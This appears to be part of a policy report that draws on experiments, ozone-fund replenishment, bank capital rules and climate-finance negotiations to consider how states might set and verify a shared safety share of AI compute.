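People may also carry out an agreement less willingly if someone else fills in the amount later. Ernst Fehr, Oliver Hart and Christian Zehnder tested this in *Contracts as Reference Points* (2011). Buyers and sellers traded either at a fixed price or within a price range, from which the buyer chose once the seller's costs were clear. The seller could then deliver lower quality, which hurt the buyer and gained the seller nothing. Sellers did this far more often when the contract had a range. The researchers' explanation is that a seller who might have received the top of the range feels cheated by a lower price, but has less reason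 to resent a fixed price set by earlier competition. The range did have the advantage that trade could go ahead when costs turned out to be high.

If states agreed on a safety share between 15 and 25 percent and a panel later set it at 24, a government that had counted on 15 might comply as cheaply as it could, by assigning its oldest chips or counting doubtful projects. It might resent the number less if a neutral panel chose it than if a rival did, but the experiment did not test this, because its sellers always dealt with the buyer who set the price.

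### What the players could not do

The players risked a few dozen euros at most, and each decided alone. A government's delegates can promise an amount that the legislature then refuses to fund, or that the next government abandons. Del Ponte and colleagues included a step to represent ratification, but the same person pledged, voted on the agreement and decided whether to join it. The experiments therefore could not show what happens when a negotiator wants an agreement and voters at home don't.

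Unlike these players, governments can also talk freely, pay each other to join, and link safety spending to trade or access to chips. Most players could exchange only numbers or grades, and other research finds that free conversation improves cooperation, so the experiments may overstate how hard it is to agree. But players could see exactly what everyone had contributed, while states dividing up safety compute would first have to verify one another's figures.

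### An announcement halfway through

One recent experiment, reported in Hurlstone, White and Newell (2025), *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, comes close to including an expert body. In it, 240 people at the University of Western Australia played in groups of six. Each started with 40 dollars and could give 0, 2 or 4 dollars in each of ten rounds. If a group gave less than the required total, its members lost 90 percent of what they had left. Some groups knew the total was 120 dollars, while for the others it could be anything from 0 to 240.

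In round 6, some of the groups facing this uncertainty unexpectedly learned that the range had narrowed. It was now 84 to 156 dollars for some of them and 108 to 132 for the others. All the groups then proposed new totals and made new pledges. Only the range of 108 to 132 dollars improved cooperation and lowered the chance of the loss, and it did not do so reliably. Groups that received no announcement also cooperated poorly, as in the earlier single-round games. Hurlstone and colleagues conclude that groups may need other measures as well.

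The order of events resembles a staged pledge, but the players did not know that the announcement was coming, so they could not delay contributing until it arrived. States that had asked a panel to report in a year could wait for the report. An intermediate target might discourage them from waiting. Hurlstone and colleagues describe an earlier ten-round game in which groups also had to reach a smaller total by the halfway point. Contributions peaked then and dropped sharply afterward, but the groups became modestly more likely to reach the final total.

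The announcement was correct and cost the players nothing, and nobody disputed it. A real panel would have to estimate the range from incomplete evidence, and governments could reject its estimate.

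## Ozone finance and bank capital: amounts calculated by experts

Every three years, governments decide how much to pay so that developing countries can give up chemicals that damage the ozone layer or warm the climate. They base the decision on an estimate by the Technology and Economic Assessment Panel (TEAP), an expert group that advises the parties to the Montreal Protocol. In November 2026 they agreed on $695 million, a little over half of the panel's lowest figure. Bank regulators used a similar process once, between 2013 and 2015, and chose a percentage within the range they first proposed.

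### What the Fund pays for

The Montreal Protocol gave developing countries more time than rich ones to phase out the chemicals it controls, but China and India still refused to join without financial help. In 1990 the parties amended the treaty so that rich countries would meet "all agreed incremental costs" of compliance, through what became the Multilateral Fund. An incremental cost is one that arises only because of the treaty. For example, the Fund might pay for the machines and training a refrigerator factory needs to switch to a different cooling gas, but not for its ordinary gas supplies, which it would have to buy anyway.

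The parties narrowed this duty with an indicative list of costs, which contains no prices. According to TEAP's *Assessment of the Funding Requirement for the Replenishment of the Multilateral Fund* (2026), the list includes converting factories, paying for patents, training staff, scrapping equipment early and destroying controlled chemicals. An Executive Committee, with seven members from developing countries and seven from developed ones, sets cost guidelines and approves projects. Recipients therefore have as many seats as donors, whereas at OpenAI senior managers alone decided what 20 percent of compute meant.

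The Fund pays countries in instalments under agreements that last several years. For HCFCs, the last ozone-depleting chemicals that developing countries may still use, the Fund holds back a tenth of the money for repair and servicing work until the plan's final year. A country that has accepted money for a complete phase-out can later ask to keep using a small amount, but the Fund gives it no extra money for changing its targets.

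The parties also avoided bargaining over each donor's share. Only developed countries have to contribute, in proportion to their United Nations budget assessments, with no share above 22 percent. If the donors' assessments add up to 60 percent of the UN budget, a donor assessed at 6 percent pays a tenth of the new money. The donors negotiate a single total, much like the players in Schmidt and Ockenfels's experiment who negotiated one minimum for everyone. The parties have also agreed on a fixed exchange rate for each period since 2000–2002. Donors therefore know what they owe in their own currencies, but the Fund receives fewer dollars if those currencies fall.

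### How the panel reaches its figure

The parties write the panel's instructions. In the Ozone Secretariat's *Decision XXXVII/6*, adopted a year before the 2026 negotiation, they asked for a method "informed by, but independent of" the Fund's business plan. They also told the panel to use prices from past projects and the maximum prices in the Executive Committee's guidelines.

The panel then set up a task force of 18 people, 12 of them from developing countries. One member, Gabrielle Dreyfus, had already written in favour of generous funding. Dreyfus, Wei and colleagues (2023), in *Ambitious Replenishment of the Multilateral Fund for Implementation of the Montreal Protocol*, presented a large replenishment as a cheap way to protect the climate, and said they were not writing for the panel. Experts who can estimate the cost of these projects will often have a view on how much governments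 should spend.

To estimate the cost of converting factories, the task force roughly multiplies the quantity of a chemical still to be eliminated by a price per kilogram. If a country's factories still use 1,000 tonnes, converting them would cost 6 million dollars at a past average of 6 dollars a kilogram, or 9 million at a guideline price of 9 dollars. The task force then deducts 15 percent, leaving 5.1 million or 7.65 million, because the Fund does not pay for the foreign-owned part of a company. In the real estimate for HCFCs, past prices gave 451 million dollars for 2027–2029 and guideline prices gave 573 million.

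The task force could not do the same for HFCs, which replaced many ozone-depleting chemicals and are powerful greenhouse gases. Countries had only recently begun their HFC plans, so there were too few past prices. The task force used the guideline prices in one scenario and allowed for the higher costs of small firms in the other. It estimated that phasing down HFC use would cost between 2.3 and 2.5 billion dollars over the nine years to 2035, and it offered two schedules for spreading that sum over three funding periods.

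The estimate depended more on the schedule than on the price assumption. Countries would need 958 million to 1.04 billion dollars for HFC use in 2027–2029 under the first schedule, and 690 million to 769 million under the second. Switching schedules changes the figure by about 270 million, while switching price assumptions changes it by about 80 million. The second schedule doesn't save any money, because it moves the 270 million to the two later periods. How fast to pay is mostly a political choice, but here it appeared as part of a technical estimate.

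Including 129 million dollars for institutions and other standing costs, the total was between 1.282 and 1.755 billion dollars. The task force also assumed that the 19 developing countries still outside the treaty's rules on HFCs would accept them by 2029. It said that changing how it treated foreign ownership and project management could add around 15 percent, and asked the parties for guidance.

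The parties responded at a working group in July (Earth Negotiations Bulletin, *Summary report, 13–17 July 2026*, 2026). They asked for three new sets of price assumptions and a high-end scenario for countries that use very little of the chemicals (Ozone Secretariat, *Suggestions for additional analysis in a supplementary report on the MLF replenishment*). The later range was $1.23 billion to $1.692 billion (allAfrica, *Rwanda*, 2026), only about 4 percent lower at each end.

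This procedure gives governments a say in the assumptions both before and after they see the estimate. The estimate may be harder to dismiss because the parties chose much of the method themselves, but they can still ignore it.

### From the estimate to the agreed sum

The parties met in Kigali from 2 to 7 November 2026 and agreed on the amount in the early hours of the last day. According to the Ozone Secretariat, the package consists of $360 million in new contributions and $335 million carried over from earlier funding. The table shows it alongside earlier amounts that TEAP lists.

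| Period | New contributions (million dollars) | Carried over | Interest | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2006–2008 | 400.4 | 59.6 | 10 | 470 |
| 2009–2011 | 400 | 73.9 | 16.1 | 490 |
| 2012–2014 | 400 | 34.9 | 15.1 | 450 |
| 2018–2020 | 500 | 34 | 6 | 540 |
| 2021–2023 | 475 | 65 | None listed | 540 |
| 2024–2026 | 525.6 | 428.7 | 10.7 | 965 |
| 2027–2029 | 360 | 335 | None listed | 695 |

The 2027–2029 replenishment is the second-largest in the Fund's history by total but the smallest by new contributions, even before allowing for inflation, since donors had promised at least 400 million in every previous replenishment since 1994. Governments can accurately use whichever description suits them.

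The totals for 2024–2026 and 2027–2029 add up to 1.66 billion dollars, but that sum counts 335 million dollars of unspent money twice, once in each period. Donors could fairly answer that the unspent money is still available, and that a fund with so much left over did not need as much as before. Recipients could say that governments had already promised that money.

The secretariat calls the package's support "adequate", but TEAP's May figures suggest that money will be tight. If the Fund paid the 129 million dollars in standing costs and the lower estimate for HCFCs, it would have 115 million dollars left for HFCs, about a sixth of the panel's lowest estimate. The Fund will probably have to delay projects, find cheaper ones or leave countries to pay more themselves.

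The panel's influence on earlier sums is also hard to establish. TEAP's *Assessment of the Funding Requirement for the Replenishment of the Multilateral Fund* (2008) estimated the funding needed for 2009–2011, and TEAP (2008) added a supplement in October. Donors then promised 400 million dollars, almost exactly what they had promised for the previous period, and 400 million again for the next. If the estimates had decided the amount, new contributions would probably have changed more over those nine years, as countries finished phasing out one group of chemicals and started on another. The panel seems to influence what the parties argue about more than it influences the final sum. IISD's *Ozone cultivates synergies to tackle environmental challenges* reports that the 965 million for 2024–2026 was the largest ever, but nearly half of it was carried over.

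The three-year cycle gives the parties a deadline, but they missed it during the pandemic. They agreed on the full amount for 2021–2023 only in July 2022, halfway through the period. The Fund could keep working in the meantime because it had an interim budget and unspent money.

### Changing the schedule without a new treaty

The panel can calculate a cost because the treaty already sets how much of each chemical countries must eliminate, and by when. Under Article 2 of the Protocol, the parties can tighten this schedule for any chemical the treaty already controls, through a procedure called adjustment, after reviewing the latest scientific and economic assessments. They must seek consensus first. If that fails, two-thirds of those voting can decide, as long as they include a majority of the developing countries and a majority of the developed countries that vote.

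An adjustment takes effect six months after the UN notifies the parties, and it binds all of them, including any that voted against it. This is stricter than the Vienna Convention's rule for annexes, which lets a party opt out by objecting in writing. In 1987 the parties agreed to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the century. They later used adjustments to move to a complete phase-out by 2000, and then, for developed countries, by 1996.

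The majority rule works mostly as a threat. A government that opposes an adjustment knows that the others could outvote it, which presumably makes it more willing to bargain. In July 2026 delegates faced a possible vote over a committee seat, and an Ozone Secretariat document records a warning that a vote would be the first failure to find consensus in the treaty's 40-year history.

Adjustments can also loosen a limit. Developing countries may use a small amount of HCFCs between 2030 and 2040. The rule originally allowed this only for servicing existing cooling equipment, but in 2018 the parties adjusted it to also allow use in fire-protection equipment, solvents for rocket engines and aerosols for treating burns.

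To control a new chemical, however, the parties need an amendment, which binds only the countries that ratify it. They adopted one for HFCs in Kigali in 2016. Ten years later, 176 of the 198 parties had ratified it, according to allAfrica's *Rwanda*. A treaty on AI compute could copy this distinction between adjustments and amendments. If it capped training compute, the parties could lower the cap by adjustment, but they would need an amendment to count the compute used to run models. The original treaty would have to define its scope broadly, because the parties could change the cap far more easily than the list of things it covers.

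### How far the ozone case carries over

By the end of 2025 the Fund had approved 4.38 billion dollars for 10,363 projects in 144 countries, and had completed 87 percent of them. The Ozone Secretariat says that the parties have phased out 99.5 percent of ozone-depleting substances. The Fund is responsible for only part of that, since richer countries paid for their own phase-out and some companies would have changed chemicals anyway.

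The parties have commissioned consultants to evaluate the Fund three times. COWIconsult completed the first study in 1995. ICF Consulting carried out the second, which the Ozone Secretariat's *Evaluation of the financial mechanism of the Montreal Protocol* (2004) summarises. The same firm, renamed ICF International, produced the third, *Evaluation of the Financial Mechanism of the Montreal Protocol* (2012). A steering panel of eight governments, including donors such as Japan and recipients such as India, guided the 2012 evaluation. The evaluators were independent of the Fund's staff, but they worked for the governments that pay into the Fund or receive its money.

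The usual objection to learning from the ozone treaty is that the problem was unusually easy. A small number of chemical companies made most of the CFCs, and they developed substitutes they could sell instead. Production is still concentrated, and for the 2026 estimate the task force had to consider HFC production in only two developing countries, China and India. Most of the money goes to users, who are much more scattered and include small workshops and repair technicians in over a hundred countries.

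Advanced AI chips also come from very few manufacturers, so inspectors would have a place to start. The comparison is weaker on substitutes, because a refrigerator factory that changes gases still sells refrigerators, whereas a company that moves compute from capabilities work to safety may fall behind its competitors. No fund could easily calculate the incremental cost of that move, because it depends on what the competitors do.

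The ozone measurements are also imperfect. Countries report their own production and use of the chemicals each year, and the panel relies on these reports, but scientists can also measure the chemicals in the air. The measured level of HFC-23, a potent greenhouse gas that factories release when they make another refrigerant, does not match what countries report. At Kigali the parties encouraged one another to share data voluntarily and asked the scientists for more analysis, but they could not agree on arrangements for new monitoring stations. An AI agreement could not be checked by sampling the air, so it would depend even more on company records and audits.

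### Loss-absorbing capacity for the largest banks

After governments rescued large banks with public money in the 2008 financial crisis, regulators wanted the banks' shareholders and lenders to bear the losses next time. In September 2013 the leaders of the G20, a group of major economies, supported the principle that the largest banks should have enough capacity to absorb losses if they failed. They left the amount to the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates national regulators, and asked it to develop proposals by the end of 2014.

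Total loss-absorbing capacity consists of shareholders' capital and long-term debt that authorities can cancel or turn into shares when a bank fails. In November 2014 the Financial Stability Board proposed a minimum of 16 to 20 percent of risk-weighted assets, a total in which a risky loan counts at close to its full value, or more, and a safe government bond at little or nothing. The Board invited comments, and regulators collected data from the banks to estimate how much new debt each possible minimum would require.

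A year later the Board set the minimum at 16 percent from 2019 and 18 percent from 2022. It also set a second minimum of 6 percent from 2019 and 6.75 percent from 2022, measured against a much wider base that counts assets with little regard to risk. A bank has to meet both.

Having two bases limits how much a bank can lower its requirement by recalculating one of them. Suppose a bank has 1,000 billion dollars of total exposure and 400 billion of risk-weighted assets. It needs 72 billion under the test based on risk-weighted assets, at 18 percent, and 67.5 billion under the test based on total exposure, so it must hold 72 billion. If the bank finds a way to calculate its risk-weighted assets as 300 billion, the first test falls to 54 billion, but the bank still needs 67.5 billion. Negotiators could use two bases for compute as well. A company that shrank its research compute on paper to raise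 its safety percentage would still have to meet a lower percentage of all compute.

Banks had good reason to lobby over the required amounts, because this kind of debt usually costs more than ordinary borrowing. They also supplied the data for the regulators' cost estimates. The outcome is consistent with both a serious study and successful lobbying. The starting minimum was the lowest figure in the proposed range, but the final minimum was the midpoint, and the second test became stricter than the draft's 6 percent. Chinese banks gained the most time. The draft had exempted the largest banks from emerging markets, while the adopted standard included them but gave them until 2025 to meet the starting minimum and 2028 to meet the final one.

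The Board reviewed the standard in 2019 and saw no need to change it. Its wider evaluation in 2021 concluded that the reforms for large banks had made them more resilient and that the benefits outweighed the costs, though it found gaps. Because the Board was judging its own work, these reviews are weaker evidence than an outside one would be. A practical test came in March 2023, when Credit Suisse was close to failure. The bank held billions in debt meant to absorb losses, enough to meet the agreed amount, but the Swiss authorities instead arranged a takeover by its rival UBS, with state support, and left much of that debt untouched.

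### What the experts could rely on

In both cases the experts had a unit to work with. Ozone experts count kilograms of named chemicals, and bank regulators count assets under rules they had already spent decades negotiating. Compute could be counted in chip-hours or FLOP, but an auditor cannot tell from either whether a project is safety work. Banking is a better precedent than ozone for that problem, because risk weights also depend on judgement, and regulators still use them but limit the damage by also calculating requirements on a second base.

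The experts in both cases also had access to data. Parties to the Protocol must report their production and use, and bank supervisors can demand figures from the companies they regulate. An AI panel without that power would have to rely on whatever companies volunteered. The disclosures that Dean and Larsen propose would need to start before the panel's work, or its first estimate would be based on little data.

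Both processes also had set dates. The Board had to report to the G20, and the ozone parties know three years ahead when the Fund will need more money. A recurring date lets the parties correct an error from one period in the next, but it also gives them a regular opportunity to pay less.

These experts had a narrower task than most AI proposals would give a panel. The ozone panel estimated the cost of following a schedule that governments had already accepted, and did not have to decide how much of a chemical was safe to use. Bank regulators could look at the losses that banks had suffered in past crises. Governments that asked a panel what share of compute is "adequate" for safety would be asking it to choose both the goal and how much compute the goal requires. They would get a more useful answer if they first agreed on a goal, such as tests that every model above a certain size must pass,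 and then asked how much compute it would take.

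## Climate targets and climate finance: three orders of settling the number and the rules

Ozone experts and bank regulators had a unit to count in before anyone asked them for an amount. Climate negotiators have settled amounts and rules in three other orders. In 1997 industrialised countries accepted emission limits in the Kyoto Protocol, but governments took until 2001 to agree how far forests would count towards them. In 2009 rich countries promised poorer ones $100 billion a year by 2020 without agreeing how to count the money or who owed how much. For the next finance goal, governments agreed only on a minimum and a deadline in 2015, held three years of technical talks, and set the amount in 2024. Mostly the same governments took part each time, which makes the cases easier to compare, but Kyoto limited emissions while the other two agreements concerned money, and 27 years separate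 Kyoto from the latest goal.

### Kyoto: targets first, forest credits later

The Kyoto Protocol limited each industrialised country's average yearly emissions for 2008 to 2012 to a percentage of its emissions in a base year, usually 1990. Growing forests absorb carbon dioxide, and the protocol let countries raise their limits with credits for some forestry and farming. It did not settle how many credits each country could claim. The parties agreed most of that in Bonn in July 2001 and the rest in Marrakesh that November.

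Den Elzen and de Moor (2001) estimated how the credits changed each country's limit in *The Bonn Agreement and Marrakesh Accords*, written for the Dutch environment ministry. Canada emitted the equivalent of about 166 million tonnes of carbon in its base year, and its 1997 limit allowed it 157 million. The credits added nearly 19 million. Canada could therefore emit 5 percent more than in the base year and still meet its target of a 6 percent cut.

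| Country or group | Limit agreed in 1997 (% of base year) | Limit with forest credits (% of base year) |
|---|---|---|
| Canada | 94 | 105.2 |
| Japan | 94 | 98.9 |
| Russia | 100 | 105 |
| Australia | 108 | 110.6 |
| New Zealand | 100 | 140.3 |
| Western Europe | 92.2 | 93.8 |
| All industrialised countries except the United States | 95.7 | 99.4 |

The countries that stayed in the protocol had promised a joint cut of 4.3 percent, and the credits reduced it to about half a percent. The journal version, *Evaluating the Bonn–Marrakesh agreement* (Den Elzen and De Moor, 2002), gives the same result, based on an estimate of 120 million tonnes of credits a year. The actual amount could have been from 70 to 195 million tonnes, which would have put the joint limit anywhere from about 2 percent below the base year to almost 2 percent above it.

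Whether the credits weakened the protocol depends on whether the forests would have grown anyway. If a country plants trees that it would not otherwise have planted, the credit matches carbon removed from the air. Even on that assumption, den Elzen and de Moor find an overall effect of 4.3 percent. If the forest was already growing, the credit lets the country emit more without removing any extra carbon.

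The United States did more damage by leaving in March 2001, before either meeting. RIVM, the Dutch institute where den Elzen and de Moor worked, estimated that the protocol would have cut emissions by 755 million tonnes of carbon in its earlier form, and by 130 million after the American withdrawal and the Bonn deal. It attributed most of the loss to the withdrawal and considered the forest credits "an acceptable price" for an agreement. Their paper *Analyzing the Kyoto Protocol under the Marrakesh Accords* likewise calls the effect of the credits "comparatively small". This is compatible with the table, because the credits removed most of the cut that the remaining countries had promised, but the United States, the biggest emitter, had promised a much larger one.

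Some of the weakness was already in the 1997 numbers. Russia's limit was 100 percent of its 1990 emissions, although its economy had shrunk sharply since then. Den Elzen and de Moor projected that Russia and its neighbours would have about 269 million tonnes of unused allowance to sell, with less than a fifth of that amount coming from forest credits. Australia could include emissions from clearing forests in its base year, so its limit of 108 percent was equal to 126 percent of its 1990 emissions from other sources. For all industrialised countries, including the United States, the advertised cut of 5.2 percent from the base year was a cut of only 3.6 percent from 1990.

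### Who gained by holding out

The protocol could take effect only when industrialised countries responsible for at least 55 percent of the group's 1990 carbon dioxide emissions had ratified it. The United States accounted for more than a third, so after it left, the protocol could take effect only if very few others stayed out. *After Marrakesh* (2002), by the campaign group EcoEquity, says that Japan, Canada, Australia and Russia knew they together held a veto and used it to win new concessions.

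The figures mostly support this. Russia, Canada and Japan received 76 of the 120 million tonnes of credits, or 64 percent, although they produced 40 percent of the remaining countries' base-year emissions. At Bonn the parties capped Russia's credits for managing forests at nearly 18 million tonnes. Four months later, in Marrakesh, they raised the cap to 33 million, although Russia's forests can hardly have changed in that time. Garry Law reported in the New Zealand Herald that the European Union wanted numerical limits on the use of credits and did not get them.

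Holding out doesn't explain every gain. New Zealand was not one of the four holdouts, but it had by far the largest increase relative to its size, probably because it had planted so many trees. Australia did hold out but gained little in 2001. The concessions also did not secure lasting support, since Australia ratified only in 2007 and Canada announced its withdrawal in 2011.

Environmental groups disagreed about the deal at the time. Bill Hare of Greenpeace told the Los Angeles Times (2001) that emissions would probably rise by 2012 if countries used all the loopholes. The Union of Concerned Scientists and the Natural Resources Defense Council, both American, considered the deal a necessary first step.

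Canada might have accepted 94 percent in 1997 only because it expected generous credits, and under strict rules it might have openly asked for 105 percent. In that case, settling the target before the rules would have done more to hide the target's weakness than to cause it. Russia's extra 15 million tonnes are harder to explain this way, because Russia gained its leverage only when the United States left.

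Drafters of a compute treaty could create the same leverage by accident. If the treaty took effect only once states with 55 percent of the world's AI chips had ratified it, and the rule for counting safety compute was still undecided, any state whose chips were needed to reach the threshold could demand that its ordinary product filters count.

### One hundred billion dollars with no counting rule

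The $100 billion finance pledge began as a political offer in Copenhagen in 2009, and the parties to the climate convention formally adopted it a year later. *Why climate-finance ‘flows’ are falling short of $100bn pledge*, an article from the British climate news site Carbon Brief, calls the figure "somewhat arbitrary" and far below what poorer countries needed. The convention obliges only 23 richer countries to provide finance, but the pledge referred to developed countries in general, and nobody divided the total among them.

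The OECD, a group of mostly wealthy countries, began tracking progress in 2015 at donor governments' request. Its report *Climate Finance Provided and Mobilised by Developed Countries in 2013‑2024* adds up four flows: money that donor governments provide directly, money from development banks and climate funds, export credits, and private investment that public money helped attract. Because developing countries also own shares in development banks, the OECD counts only the part of each bank's finance that it attributes to developed countries. That part is about 71 percent for the World Bank's main lending arm and 29 percent for the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank, which China helped found.

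The charity Oxfam publishes a much lower estimate of what the same donors really gave. The two series are below, in billions of dollars. The OECD's totals are in its *Developed countries exceed USD 100 billion climate finance goal* (2026) and in Oxfam's latest note, *Climate Finance Short-Changed, 2026 Update* (Kowalzig, Cherry-Virdee and colleagues, 2026). Oxfam's range for 2022 is from its *Climate Finance Shadow Report* and is only roughly comparable with the later figures, because Oxfam has since refined its method.

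| Year | OECD total | Oxfam's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 83.3 | Not covered here |
| 2021 | 89.6 | Not covered here |
| 2022 | 115.9 | 28–35 |
| 2023 | 132.8 | 31–42.5 |
| 2024 | 136.7 | 32.5–44.5 |

By the OECD's count, donors missed the goal in 2020 and 2021 and have exceeded it since. Data for 2025, the last year of the pledge, will not be available before 2027. By Oxfam's count, donors have not reached half of the goal in any of the three years.

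Most of the gap comes from loans. Suppose a donor lends $100 million for a road, with flood protection as a secondary aim. Donors choose what percentage of such a project to report as climate finance, so a donor that uses 50 percent would report $50 million. Oxfam's low estimate uses 30 percent, the most cautious figure that any donor uses, which leaves $30 million. Oxfam then counts only what the donor gives away by lending below market rates. If that is worth a fifth of the loan, $6 million remains. Oxfam's estimate also seems to leave out private investment, as it starts from data on government and development-bank finance. According to the OECD, donors mobilised $30.5 billion of private money in 2024.

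Kowalzig and colleagues accept that the OECD's totals follow the method donors agreed on. The dispute is over what the pledge promised. A $100 million loan buys a country $100 million of equipment for a solar plant, so its face value is a reasonable measure of the cash that arrives. It is a poor measure of the cost to the donor, who can make a profit on a loan at market rates. The OECD does this work for donors and Oxfam campaigns for more grants, so neither is neutral.

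The counting method also affects what donors choose to give. A loan adds as much to the total as a grant of the same size but costs the donor much less. In July 2026 Britain said it would use savings from switching some climate finance from grants to loans to help pay for a cap on bus fares at home, according to *Urgent climate finance pleas at COP31 face a non-urgent response* (2026), a news analysis. If Britain counts the loans at face value, its reported contribution need not fall.

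Recent growth in climate finance has come from sources that cost donor governments relatively little. In 2024 direct public finance from donor governments fell by $6.3 billion, according to a summary of the OECD's data by the Jamaica Stock Exchange. Private finance rose by a third, or about $7.6 billion, more than the increase in the total. Kowalzig and colleagues calculate that the real effort behind direct finance in 2024 was at best 64 percent of the reported amount, compared with 22 percent for finance through development banks.

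Donors were $16.7 billion short in 2020, but nobody could say which governments had broken the promise because it had never been divided among them. The number still had some effect, because critics could measure climate finance against it every year and show that donors met it two years late. They could not have done this with a promise of "adequate" finance.

### The Baku goal: a minimum and three years of talks

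In 2015, the parties agreed to set a new climate finance goal before 2025 of at least $100 billion a year, taking account of developing countries' needs and priorities, according to OECD's *The New Collective Quantified Goal on Climate Finance* (2024). A work programme of technical and political meetings, open to academics, campaigners and companies, ran from 2022 to 2024.

*The New Collective Quantified Goal decision* (Pettinotti, Tan and Watson, 2025), a study for the British think tank ODI, concludes that the programme pushed governments to say early on where they stood on the amount, the contributors and the purposes of the money. But the parties did not adopt the text the programme produced. Its participants had no power to choose between the positions, and negotiators went to Baku, Azerbaijan, in November 2024 with the main disputes unresolved.

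The experts mostly contributed estimates of need. Developing countries' own climate plans implied costs of $455 billion to $584 billion a year up to 2030. One draft at Baku, published by the UNFCCC, still had four versions of this estimate in square brackets, which negotiators use for wording they have not agreed on. The versions differed mainly in how they rounded the figures and whether they gave a yearly amount or a total, so the dispute was probably more about presentation than cost.

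Ministers settled the amount in the last days of the conference. Developed countries offered $200 billion a year, then $250 billion, and finally $300 billion after the conference had run into extra time, according to Pakistan's Ministry of Climate Change. The COP29 Presidency, which chaired the conference, acknowledged that the $250 billion in its draft reflected what developed countries had submitted. The poorest countries alone had asked for $220 billion a year, Fortune (2024) reported. The final figure is between half and two-thirds of the needs estimated for 2030, and donors have until 2035 to reach it. Much as with the ozone fund, negotiators argued around the experts' estimate but settled on a sum set by the donors' limits.

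In the final text (UNFCCC 2024), the parties set a goal of at least $300 billion a year by 2035, "with developed country Parties taking the lead". They also called on "all actors" to work together to enable at least $1.3 trillion a year from public and private sources. Pettinotti and colleagues stress that the larger figure is a call, not a commitment. Because the call is addressed to all actors, no particular party is responsible if the money does not appear.

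The new goal has more rules than the old one, and one of them makes it easier to meet by counting all climate finance from development banks, not only the part attributed to developed countries. In 2024 the banks provided $71.3 billion, and the OECD counted $50.5 billion of it. The remaining $20.8 billion would now count, and so could another $6.6 billion of private money linked to it. If both count, the 2024 total rises from $136.7 billion to about $164 billion, and the distance to $300 billion shrinks by a sixth without anyone paying more. One reasonable argument for the change is that China and other developing countries also own these banks and their contributions deserve recognition. But if the first results under the new goal are compared with the old totals, some of the growth will come only from the change in what counts.

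The parties left other rules open. They agreed that developed countries would be "taking the lead" but did not say what share those countries owe. It is unclear whether money that developing countries give one another directly counts toward the $300 billion. The parties also did not define "highly concessional" loans, set a minimum for grants, or clarify how to count different kinds of private finance. *From headline trillions to actual millions* (2025), by the French climate economics institute I4CE, concludes that the decision "left most of the key operational issues unresolved".

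A committee of the climate convention will publish the first progress report in 2028, and the parties plan to review the decision in 2030. The OECD's *Unpacking the USD 300 billion goal and the USD 1.3 trillion* (2025) lists affirming the scope of the $300 billion as one of three priorities before the 2028 report. If the parties do this in time, they will have taken four years to settle the rules, as they did for forests under the Kyoto Protocol.

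### After Baku

Donors have offered little detail about how they will reach $300 billion. Britain and Germany wrote in October 2025 that they were "committed to be amongst the countries taking the lead" (UK government, *Open letter on climate finance*, 2025). A year later Britain had published a new multi-year pledge, but Germany had not.

Most donors' earlier pledges expired in 2025. In November 2026 Carbon Brief calculated that pledged public finance had fallen by about 71 percent, from around $40 billion a year to less than $12 billion. A blog hostile to climate policy quotes the analysis at length (energysecurityfreedom, in *When It Comes to Climate, Follow the Money, Because It’s Disappearing*). Only five countries had announced new multi-year pledges, and Britain was the only major donor among them. The figures count pledges rather than payments. The total will rise if France, Germany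 and Japan publish plans, but it is unlikely to recover fully, because Carbon Brief expects no pledge from the United States, and the Trump administration will take the country out of the UN climate process in February 2027, according to موندي, in *فشل «كوب 31» لم يكن بسبب الوقود الأحفوري*.

At the 2025 conference in Brazil, governments agreed to triple finance for adaptation, which is protection against floods, droughts and other effects of climate change, but they did not agree on the base amount to be tripled. According to Business Today's *COP31 promises to triple adaptation finance by 2035*, tripling $20 billion yields $60 billion a year and tripling $40 billion yields $120 billion.

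Developing countries wanted that gap filled at the next conference, COP31, which met in Antalya, Turkey, in November 2026. Shortly beforehand, the EU's climate commissioner, Wopke Hoekstra, called talk of new money "dead in the water", according to Mint's *COP31's failure*. The draft of the main political agreement, the Antalya pact, dropped a proposed target of $120 billion for adaptation and postponed the question of the base until November 2027.

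Then the pact itself failed when the EU, the UK and several climate-vulnerable countries rejected it in the final hours (Carbon Brief's *COP31* (2026)). The main dispute was over fossil fuels, because the draft did not clearly commit governments to moving away from them. In *'Antalya pact' at COP 31 collapses as EU brinkmanship derails decision*, Chatterjee and Kung (2026) hold the EU chiefly responsible and say many developing countries had been willing to accept the pact despite its weak finance provisions. Their publisher, the Third World Network, campaigns for developing countries, and other accounts put more emphasis on the countries that refused to mention fossil fuels.

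The parties adopted a plan for two more years of talks on finance, but it includes no new amount. Governments can send in their views until 28 February 2027, and the parties will review the work in November 2027 and November 2028 (Libnanews' *COP31*). Donors at the conference promised $50.2 million to the Adaptation Fund, which pays for projects that help countries adapt to climate change. That is about a sixth of the fund's yearly target. The United States, the UK, Canada, France, Italy and Australia promised it nothing (Yeni Şafak's *COP31 pledges to Adaptation Fund reach only $50.2 million*).

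### National targets every five years

The Paris Agreement of 2015 works by pledge-and-review. Every five years each country submits a new target, which should go further than its last one. The agreement sets a shared temperature goal but no common number for national effort.

Many targets have become stricter. The EU first promised to cut its emissions by at least 40 percent from 1990 levels by 2030, and later raised this to 55 percent. Around 2015, the UN's environment programme estimated that the world would warm by 3 to 3.5°C this century if countries met their first set of targets. Ten years later, its estimate for the latest set was 2.3 to 2.5°C. Part of the change comes from revised methods, and much of the rest probably comes from cheaper solar and wind power, which would have made stricter targets affordable under any treaty.

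Repeated revision has not made national targets comparable. The EU measures its cuts from 1990 and the United States measured its cuts from 2005, while China's target for 2035 is a cut of 7 to 10 percent from a peak whose level it did not specify. Chatterjee and Kung report that the parties again failed at Antalya to agree on guidance about what a national target should contain, so the question goes automatically to the next conference. Raising a target also does not bind a reluctant government. The United States promised a cut of 50 to 52 percent by 2030, about twice its first target, and then left the agreement.

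### How much the order explains

Whichever part the parties settled last ended up favouring the countries that had to cut emissions or pay. Kyoto's limits stayed at their 1997 levels, but the credits made them easier to meet. The $100 billion climate finance goal never changed, but donors met it largely with loans and private money. The amount was the part left open before Baku, and it ended up well below the estimated needs. The order seems to have determined where a weakness appeared, and how easily outsiders could see it, more than whether there was one.

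The total effort depended more on governments' willingness to act than on the rules. President George W. Bush objected to Kyoto's cost and to the lack of limits for China and India, and no forest rule could have changed either. Climate finance is now falling along with other aid, which shrank by 23.1 percent in 2025, according to a German study reported in News.at's *UNO-Klimakonferenz mit Klimafinanzierung als "Dauerbrenner"*. A better definition of "highly concessional" probably would not have protected it.

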